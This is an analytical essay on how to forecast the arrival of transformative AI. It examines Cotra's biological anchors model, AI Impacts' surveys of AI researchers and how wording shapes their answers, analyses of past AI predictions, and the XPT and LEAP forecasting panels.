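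Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's critique concerned assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made, such as that people would develop transformative AI by training a brain-sized network with brute computation. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way of finding limits, because if brute-force training would work by some year, a cleverer method can only make AI arrive sooner. Even the evolution anchor, taken alone, gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2090.

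This is a good answer to the claim that biology is no use to forecasters. The anchors give a reason to doubt that transformative AI must be centuries away, provided that today's training methods would work at that scale. But an upper limit is a poor guide to the most likely date, and Cotra wrote that the model's 2020 probabilities were roughly her own overall view. If people might find a method needing less computation than any of the anchors, her best guess should have been earlier than the limit. Yudkowsky argued much the same, that if the current methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first.

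As of 2026, Astral Codex Ten finds no sign of the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected. AI has improved mainly because developers used more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky's conclusion that 2050 was too late has held up better than his reason for it.

### Which input was wrong

Alexander attributes the late date to Cotra badly underestimating algorithmic progress, but he thinks she got spending and hardware prices about right. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and gave a median of 2043. When the forecaster John Crox replaced its inputs with Epoch's in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

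Cotra admitted that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two or three years for a transformative task, because many researchers had worked directly on image benchmarks, whereas nobody could yet work directly on a transformative task.

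With the original 16-month figure, algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year, and the medium-horizon date with the spending ceiling moves from 2045 to 2037. Cotra's decision to slow the trend therefore accounts for more than half of the 14-year gap in the table. Alexander told a reader that she would have been much too late even if she had adjusted the trend in the other direction, but this understates the adjustment's effect.

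His explanation also depends on Epoch's figure of 3.0. Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. With Epoch's growth in computation, the medium-horizon anchor gives these dates:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Date training becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| 3× | 2031 |
| 6× | 2028 |
| 16× | 2026 |
| 60× | 2025 |

At the top of the range, developers could already have afforded to train a transformative model, but the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. If 60-fold is the right input, Cotra's medium-horizon requirement was probably too low, and correcting that input alone would have made her forecast too early.

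The high estimates probably measure how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls, which may include savings from training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Those savings are available only after somebody has built the larger model, so they don't help anyone build the first transformative one. This suggests a figure nearer the bottom of the range, though it doesn't settle whether the figure should be 3 or 6. Alexander notes that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

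There is also no outcome yet to compare with the corrected forecast. Alexander instead compares it with what other forecasters now expect, and says that 2030 "matches the current vibes". Those forecasters could all be wrong, and many of them rely on the same Epoch data.

Some critics had noticed earlier that the algorithmic forecast was weak. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's Law would continue, and mentioned briefly that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research expected faster algorithmic progress. He also objected that Cotra had used single values for the trends instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today.

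In the Astral Codex Ten comments, a reader of Alexander's review suggested a less flattering explanation: social pressure might have determined a respectable date in advance, and if the algorithmic estimate had been right, another input would have been changed to compensate. Alexander replied that only one usable study existed at the time, which left Cotra little freedom. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update had shortened the forecast in about five ways without raising the rate of algorithmic progress, so the model had plenty of room to adjust. Social pressure could therefore have affected the forecast, but this doesn't show that it did.

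Alexander is less convincing on the anchors than on the trends. He says that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience per data point in training, and a model might learn from short pieces of experience and still carry out long tasks, a possibility she considered in 2020. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now work for hours, which is, if anything, evidence for short-horizon training.

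The lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP became affordable in about 2024, and no economic transformation followed. This counts against that anchor, but Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%. She gave 20% to the short-horizon anchor, which requires about 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If Epoch's trends continue, that will become affordable only around 2027, so training runs over the next few years will be a more informative test of her model.

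## Surveys of AI researchers, 1972 to 2026

Cotra made separate estimates for brains, chips, spending and algorithms, and one bad estimate was enough to move her date by years. A simpler method is to ask AI researchers when they expect AI to match humans. Since 1972 the median answers have ranged from 2022 to 2164. The surveys covered different people at different times, but much of the spread comes from the wording of the question.

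### Two early polls

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published a poll of British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. It is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, 67 people took part in 1972. About a third of them expected human-level intelligence in 20 years, another third in 50 years, and the rest later. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 answers, with a median of 50 years, or 2022.

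Herbert Simon had predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work by 1985. His view was not typical of his colleagues, since about two-thirds of the people in Michie's poll expected human-level AI no earlier than 2022. The poll was crude, though, because it seems to have offered only five answers, and someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

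| Group | Asked | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 |
| All four | 549 | 170 | 2040 |

The combined median of 2040 depends heavily on the second group, which supplied 72 of the 170 answers and gave the earliest date. Its members had chosen to attend conferences about human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom's own summary, "around 2040-2050", is fairer. Not everybody they asked was an AI expert. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* notes that the 88 people from the philosophy conference included about 15 from a workshop on philosophy and the web, many of whom didn't answer.

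### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. The series began in 2016 and has kept most of its questions nearly identical, so answers can be compared across years. The dates below are for a 50% chance, assuming no major disruption stops scientific work.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
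| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts and its collaborators sent the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The project used the same two conferences in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). From 2023 it invited authors from five conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, while its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives 2060.

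According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent invitations for the newest survey to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and had 1,580 left after removing the people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the project's own 2023 survey was larger.

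The predicted date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were just the time that had passed. The date then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months, and the releases very likely contributed to the change.

A shift this large suggests that the 2022 respondents were badly surprised, but it doesn't mean the date will keep moving at this speed. Researchers who expected to give an earlier date a year later should have given it already. A forecaster who extends the trend in the medians therefore assumes that researchers will keep being surprised in the same direction. They may well be, but their survey answers can't establish that their forecasts are still too late.

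AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, about 21 months after collecting them, so the respondents had not seen any of the AI systems of 2025 or 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it around 2030.

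Most of the difference between that date and 2042 probably comes from the definition. Cybernews asked about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Such a system doesn't have to be cheaper than the person, do physical work, or cover every task. With only 103 respondents, the poll is weak evidence about researchers in general.

In the same poll, 52% thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought that it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% gave both answers. Those people may expect a breakthrough soon, but there is no trend line for breakthroughs, so their dates are guesses about when one will happen.

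AI Impacts has also asked researchers about Good's intelligence explosion. In its 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% of respondents thought the argument for one was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

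### How AI Impacts calculates a group's date

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, giving a curve that starts at zero today and can rise early or late, steeply or slowly. It then averages these curves. A date such as 2047 is the year in which the average reaches 50%, rather than the middle answer in a list of dates.

Take two invented respondents. Anna gives HLMI a 10% chance within a year and a half, 50% within 10 years and 90% within 33. Ben gives it 10% within 15 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 332. Both sets of answers fit gamma curves exactly, and the curves give these probabilities:

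| Years from now | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

Anna's median is 10 years and Ben's is 100, so the median of their medians is 55 years. The average of their curves reaches 50% after only 26 years. Anna is fairly sure that HLMI will exist by then, so even a small probability from Ben brings the average up to half.

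The result also depends on how confident each person is, even if their medians stay the same. Suppose Ben keeps his median of 100 years but becomes much more confident in it, giving a 10% chance by year 80 and a 90% chance by year 120. He now gives almost no chance to the next few decades, so the group's date moves from 26 years to nearly 70.

In the 2023 survey, the averaged probability of HLMI reached 50% in 2047. The share of individual researchers whose median was before 2047 could be higher or lower than half, so a headline such as "half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047" misdescribes the result.

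Averaging the curves is defensible because it keeps the extreme views that a median would ignore, but other choices are defensible too. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski uses the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He also replaces the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's three points. The choice of curve made only a small difference to the group's answer.

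### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts asks for the three points in two ways. It gives some respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks for the corresponding years. It gives others three periods, such as the next 10 or 20 years, and asks for the probabilities. A respondent with a settled view would describe the same probability curve in both formats.

AI researchers as a group give inconsistent forecasts when the same question is framed differently. In the 2016 survey, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median of 40 years. Others, asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, gave a median of 30%. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the groups should have had similar beliefs and the second median should have been about 50%.

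AI Impacts also found that, for most of the individual tasks and occupations in the survey, people asked for probabilities gave later forecasts than people asked for years. This is probably because both groups start from a number that feels moderate. For an event that has never happened, 20% or 30% feels like a cautious probability and 40 or 50 years feels like a cautious wait, but these answers imply different timelines. AI Impacts averages the two groups together, which at least keeps the result from depending on a single wording.

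### Asking about tasks or occupations

The second difference in wording, which matters far more, is that HLMI covers every *task* while FAOL covers every *occupation*. Both questions exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

In all four surveys, the FAOL date is at least 56 years after the HLMI date, even though HLMI should bring FAOL with it. An occupation is a collection of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, reads scans, operates and talks to families, and a machine that did each of these better and more cheaply would be a better and cheaper surgeon. FAOL could even come first, since machines might be able to do every job while people were still better at some task that nobody pays for.

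AI Impacts asked each respondent only one of the two questions, so no individual had to contradict himself to produce this result. Among respondents in 2016 who gave probabilities, the median chance of arrival within twenty years was 10% for HLMI but 0.01% for FAOL, even though the two should arrive at about the same time.

Portfolio.hu reports that the researchers who ran the newest survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording may contribute. Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they expect to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about difficult jobs first would naturally lead them to give a later date for all occupations. The HLMI question covers "every task"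 but doesn't first have respondents think about the difficult ones.

On this explanation, FAOL might be the better question, since it makes people think about what "every" includes. But people who focus on the hardest case can also overestimate how long automation will take, especially if they imagine a separate machine being built for each job. If one general system could learn most jobs, the last job might be automated soon after the first. Some respondents may also have taken adoption into account, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

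A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also casts doubt on the HLMI date. Its definition was much easier to satisfy, since machines only had to beat the median worker, and not at every task. Researchers from the same two conferences gave that milestone a 50% chance by 2060. Three years earlier, researchers from those conferences had given 2061 for machines that beat every human at every task. Respondents seem to have estimated when "very advanced AI" in general would arrive and paid limited attention to the definition.

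All this suggests that most researchers have no date in mind until they are asked, and then base their estimate on whatever the question makes them think of. The median answers to the 2016 question about full automation of labour (FAOL) were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 for 50% and 200 for 90%. These look more like round numbers chosen to express increasingly long periods than the output of a model.

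A single date from one wording is uncertain by at least several decades, even before allowing for the chance that all the researchers are wrong. Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) as two measurements of the same thing. With the 2023 data, this gives a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. Pooling avoids an arbitrary choice between the questions, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups of respondents, few of whom may have believed it. People who quote only 2047, the HLMI date, make that arbitrary choice without mentioning it. In 2022, AI Impacts acknowledged that its HLMI figure was biased because it left out the answers about FAOL.

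Comparisons over time are more reliable, since a biased question should skew answers in the same direction each time it is repeated unchanged. But from 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date moved two years earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later, so the surveys don't show clearly whether researchers became more optimistic in that period. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, which is the most trustworthy result in the series.

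Answers about human extinction and similar outcomes are less sensitive to wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace replies to critics of the project's extinction figures by pointing out that the 2023 survey asked about such outcomes in four slightly different questions. Three produced a median of 5% and one a median of 10%, so researchers don't answer at random. But 5% is also a common way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and four groups could give similar answers without having calculated anything.

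### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The table lists tasks from the 2016 survey, with the year by which respondents expected a 50% chance that AI could do each one.

| Task | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of *Angry Birds* better than the best people | 2019 | People still won that year's contest against programs | AI was late |
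| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | AI about 1 year early |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players, seeing only the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar beat 99.8% of ranked players in 2019, but not the very best, and with an easier view of the game | Partly met, 3 years early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots can fold laundry, but generally more slowly | AI at least 4 years late |
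| Write simple algorithms in the language Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | AI 3 years early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Chatbots did so for widely spoken languages by 2023 | AI about 1 year early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 did so in 2023 | AI 3 years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90 | AI 25 years early |

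Several of these judgements are debatable. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, for example, and teachers may disagree about how good an essay is. But it is fairly clear that AI learned to write, translate and program sooner than researchers expected, and learned to handle cloth later than they expected. This fits Moravec's ranking, which puts moving and handling things among the last abilities machines acquire.

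The forecasts for tasks due within ten years were mostly wrong by only a few years, a respectable result given how much AI changed after 2016. The Putnam forecast was 25 years too late, but other long-range forecasts may be too early by as much. As of 2026, a forecast of 2050 can be shown to be wrong only if the event has already happened. If it is too early, that won't be known until after 2050.

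Another mathematical milestone is harder to judge. Respondents in 2016 expected a 50% chance that by about 2060 AI would routinely choose and prove theorems worth publishing in the best journals. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites the collection and a *Le Monde* headline in which a mathematician complains that OpenAI has "annihilated" his field of research.

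Computer programs have verified many of the proofs, but OpenAI says that the others may contain errors. Journals have not yet had time to decide which results they would publish. The milestone may therefore still be unmet, particularly the part about choosing the theorems. If AI has met it, the forecast date was more than thirty years too late.

The 2016 respondents expected AI to produce publishable mathematics in 2060, just a year before HLMI, which suggests they saw it as one of the last things machines would learn. AI now does mathematics at or close to that level, yet can't reliably fold a shirt as fast as a shop assistant. It seems more likely that the respondents had the order wrong than that HLMI is very close, as their order would imply. Excellent mathematics is therefore probably weaker evidence about the remaining tasks than they would have assumed.

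Some forecasts from the 2023 survey have come true early. Grace and colleagues reported at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, and would download and fine-tune a large language model without help. By 2026, commercial coding agents could do both, at least in simple cases. Although respondents already knew about GPT-4 in October 2023, they expected progress on these tasks to be somewhat slower than it was.

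### Who answers, and who doesn't

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts invited to the newest survey didn't answer, which could change the result considerably if their views differ from those of the respondents. For example, if respondents give HLMI an average 50% chance by 2042 and non-respondents would have given 30%, the average for everyone invited is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 30%, or 32%, and the date when that average reaches 50% is well after 2042. If non-respondents would have given 60%, the average is 59% and the date is earlier than 2042.

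The bias could run in either direction. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that many researchers aren't much concerned about AI risks and may never have opened the survey. People who think powerful AI is a century away are probably less likely to worry about it, and if they didn't respond, the published dates are too early.

According to Portfolio.hu, the researchers who ran the newest survey think that people at the leading AI companies are probably missing too, because these companies now publish less at the conferences used to choose whom to invite. Staff at these companies tend to expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff also expected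 AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

More answers from company staff would therefore probably bring the date forward, but would less clearly make it more accurate. These researchers see new models months before anyone else, which should help with forecasts for the next year or two. They have also chosen to work at companies that promise powerful AI soon, and many own shares in them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a version of this problem for the whole field, since people who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to make a career of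 it, and this bias would remain even if every researcher responded.

Grace and her colleagues revealed little about the subject in their invitations, so that people's views on it would not affect whether they took part, and they offered payment. Lilly gave them credit for trying. These measures should help recruit people who would have ignored a survey about the dangers of AI, but they don't help recruit researchers who are too busy to answer any survey, and the busiest may work at the leading companies.

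Non-response may distort comparisons between surveys less than it distorts the dates themselves. If the same sort of person declines each time, the shift from 2047 to 2042 is real even if both dates are wrong. This argument is good for surveys with similar response rates but weakens as the rate falls, and the rate has fallen by half since 2016. The drop from 15% to 10% could easily have changed who responds, and a five-year shift is small enough for that to explain some of it. The 12-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain this way, because the response rate fell only from 17% to 15%.

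### Does building AI help people to date it?

AI researchers know which methods work and which problems remain, and this should help them predict the next few years. But the date of HLMI also depends on investment, chip production, and future discoveries. Few AI researchers study these factors, and Grace and colleagues say that very few of their respondents have thought at length about the long-term effects of AI.

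The surveys give respondents little time to think. In the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts estimates that the whole survey takes about 15 minutes and asks people to "just give us your current best guesses". The date for HLMI is one of many answers, so a typical respondent is unlikely to have spent more than a few minutes on it. More time doesn't guarantee a better date, since Cotra spent far longer on hers and still had to move it by a decade two years later, but it does let other people see which assumption was wrong.

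The 2016 survey found little sign that researchers agree more as they learn more, as they should if expertise led to accurate dates. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those who had studied in North America in about 74, although both groups published at the same conferences. Researchers with more citations didn't give noticeably different dates. Place of study predicted the answers better than citations did, which would be unexpected if the answers came mainly from technical knowledge.

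Experts may still be more accurate than other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. AI experts underestimated progress but came closer than superforecasters or the general public. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These were short-range forecasts during a period of unusually fast progress, which favours anyone who leans towards early dates, so a period of slower progress could reverse the ranking.

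## Forecasting panels, and how earlier predictions turned out

People usually trust forecasters who have been right before, but nobody has been proven right about when human-level AI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived yet. Researchers have instead looked for patterns in old predictions and scored forecasters on questions that could be answered sooner.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had found them by searching the literature. Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for AI that could think roughly as well as a person.

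Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If somebody gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. Vague predictions needed a judgement call. For instance, a 1970 claim that AI would arrive "within thirty years" could count as 1985 or 2000. Some predictions were for AI slightly below human level and others were for superintelligence. Armstrong left those years unchanged because there were few of each kind, in about equal numbers.

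The experts' dates often differed by 50 years. If two dates are 50 years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, so Armstrong and Sotala took these differences as strong evidence that experts were not predicting AI well.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years away. A common explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong until the researcher's career is nearly over. People may also choose twenty just because it is a round number.

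Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. The cluster contained 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones, and they concluded that both groups might be guessing in the same way. But with samples this small, chance could produce a gap of twenty percentage points, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed. AI Impacts later reported that the comparison also rested on a spreadsheet error, and that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The paper therefore doesn't establish that experts are no better than non-experts at predicting when AI will arrive, though people still cite it for that claim.

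Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If predictions were spread evenly over the sixty years around that date, about 17% would fall in the same window, so there is little sign of the law. The weaker claim, that people expect AI at some point before they die, is harder to test because anyone under about sixty who predicts AI in twenty years fits it, whatever their motive.

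By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI, and most of the rest were still in the future. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the failed predictions had been for about as many years ahead as the others, and suggested that newer ones might have the same biases. This is possible, but they had no successful predictions for comparison, and successful ones might have looked the same. If people predict every year that AI is twenty years away, the predictions made twenty years before it arrives will be right. A sample like this can show that forecasters disagree and have a favourite interval, but not that someone who predicted 2032 in 2012 was wrong.

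### Why experts might be bad at this

Armstrong and Sotala had a theoretical reason to expect poor predictions. Psychologists who study expertise have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task, get quick feedback, and can break the problem into parts. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive by 2030 has to wait forty years for one result, and can't use it to improve the predictions they make in the meantime.

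They also distinguished *grind*, progress that comes from effort and money, from *insight*. People can estimate grind fairly well. Video game companies, for example, often announce release dates that are too optimistic but not absurd. Mathematicians rarely say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because they don't know what idea the proof needs. Forecasters who base their predictions on computing power treat AI as grind, so they have to show that no new insight is necessary, and many don't.

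Experts can partly make up for the lack of feedback by building models, as Cotra did, and by making interim predictions that can be checked sooner. Armstrong and Sotala used Good's 1962 chapter as an example of a prediction based only on feeling.

It is also hard to know in advance which expert to believe. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of the field in the following decade. The Dartmouth proposal came from leading researchers and would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its time, but it was wildly inaccurate. Dreyfus was an outsider, yet much of his criticism turned out to be right. Volunteers who checked the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* found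 them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers made forecasts, argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to pay for it, so for distant questions the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

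One question concerned "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. Another asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which avoided the need for a definition. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these medians:

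| Group | Advanced AI (90% range) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so a few more respondents could have changed the medians a lot. As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%.

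A questionnaire after the tournament produced some contradictory answers. The AI experts gave a median chance of 15% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a median of only 5% that it would do so before 2100. Among the superforecasters, 26% gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072, a gap too large for two extra years to explain. As in the surveys of researchers, answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

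People with good forecasting records also disagree. Hadshar also quotes Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, who in January 2023 gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. The superforecasters in the tournament had given a 1% chance of Bostrom's announcement by the same year. The gap is very large, even allowing for the different definitions and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts.

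### Which forecasts came true

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
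| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The experts had given each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. Together they therefore favour the experts by much less than the 65 or so to 1 that independent results would give, and by something much closer to the ratio for a single result, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

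The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. This gives some support to the AI Futures Project's preference for extrapolation over intuition, although extrapolating to a date for AGI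 would still require a threshold.

The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and the dangers they expected by 2100. That analysis covered risks, not AGI dates, but it is a reason not to assume that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to later decades.

The superforecasters earned their name on questions about the much nearer future. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody has tested whether they keep any advantage at thirty years.

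### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that

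- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The panel forecast whether more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, in which year, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

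The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, an expert with exactly these views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057 or 2058.

This AGI doesn't have to do physical work or cost less than a person, so in those respects it is easier to achieve than the HLMI in the researcher surveys. Researchers nevertheless gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, eight years before the LEAP date. Different people answered the two questions, and the researcher surveys assumed that nothing would disrupt scientific progress. LEAP's wording may also have pushed its date later, since someone who expects AGI in 2040 might expect the panel to argue about it until 2045. The institute's own post is not entirely clear about the definition, because a footnote describes AGI as beating the best humans at most non-physical work,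 which is stricter than the question's wording in one way and looser in another.

An earlier LEAP question drew more serious criticism. Panelists were given descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that each fitted best. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so panelists who expected much less had no suitable answer. The institute had also reported the results as the probabilities of the scenarios, which it had not asked for, and later corrected the wording.

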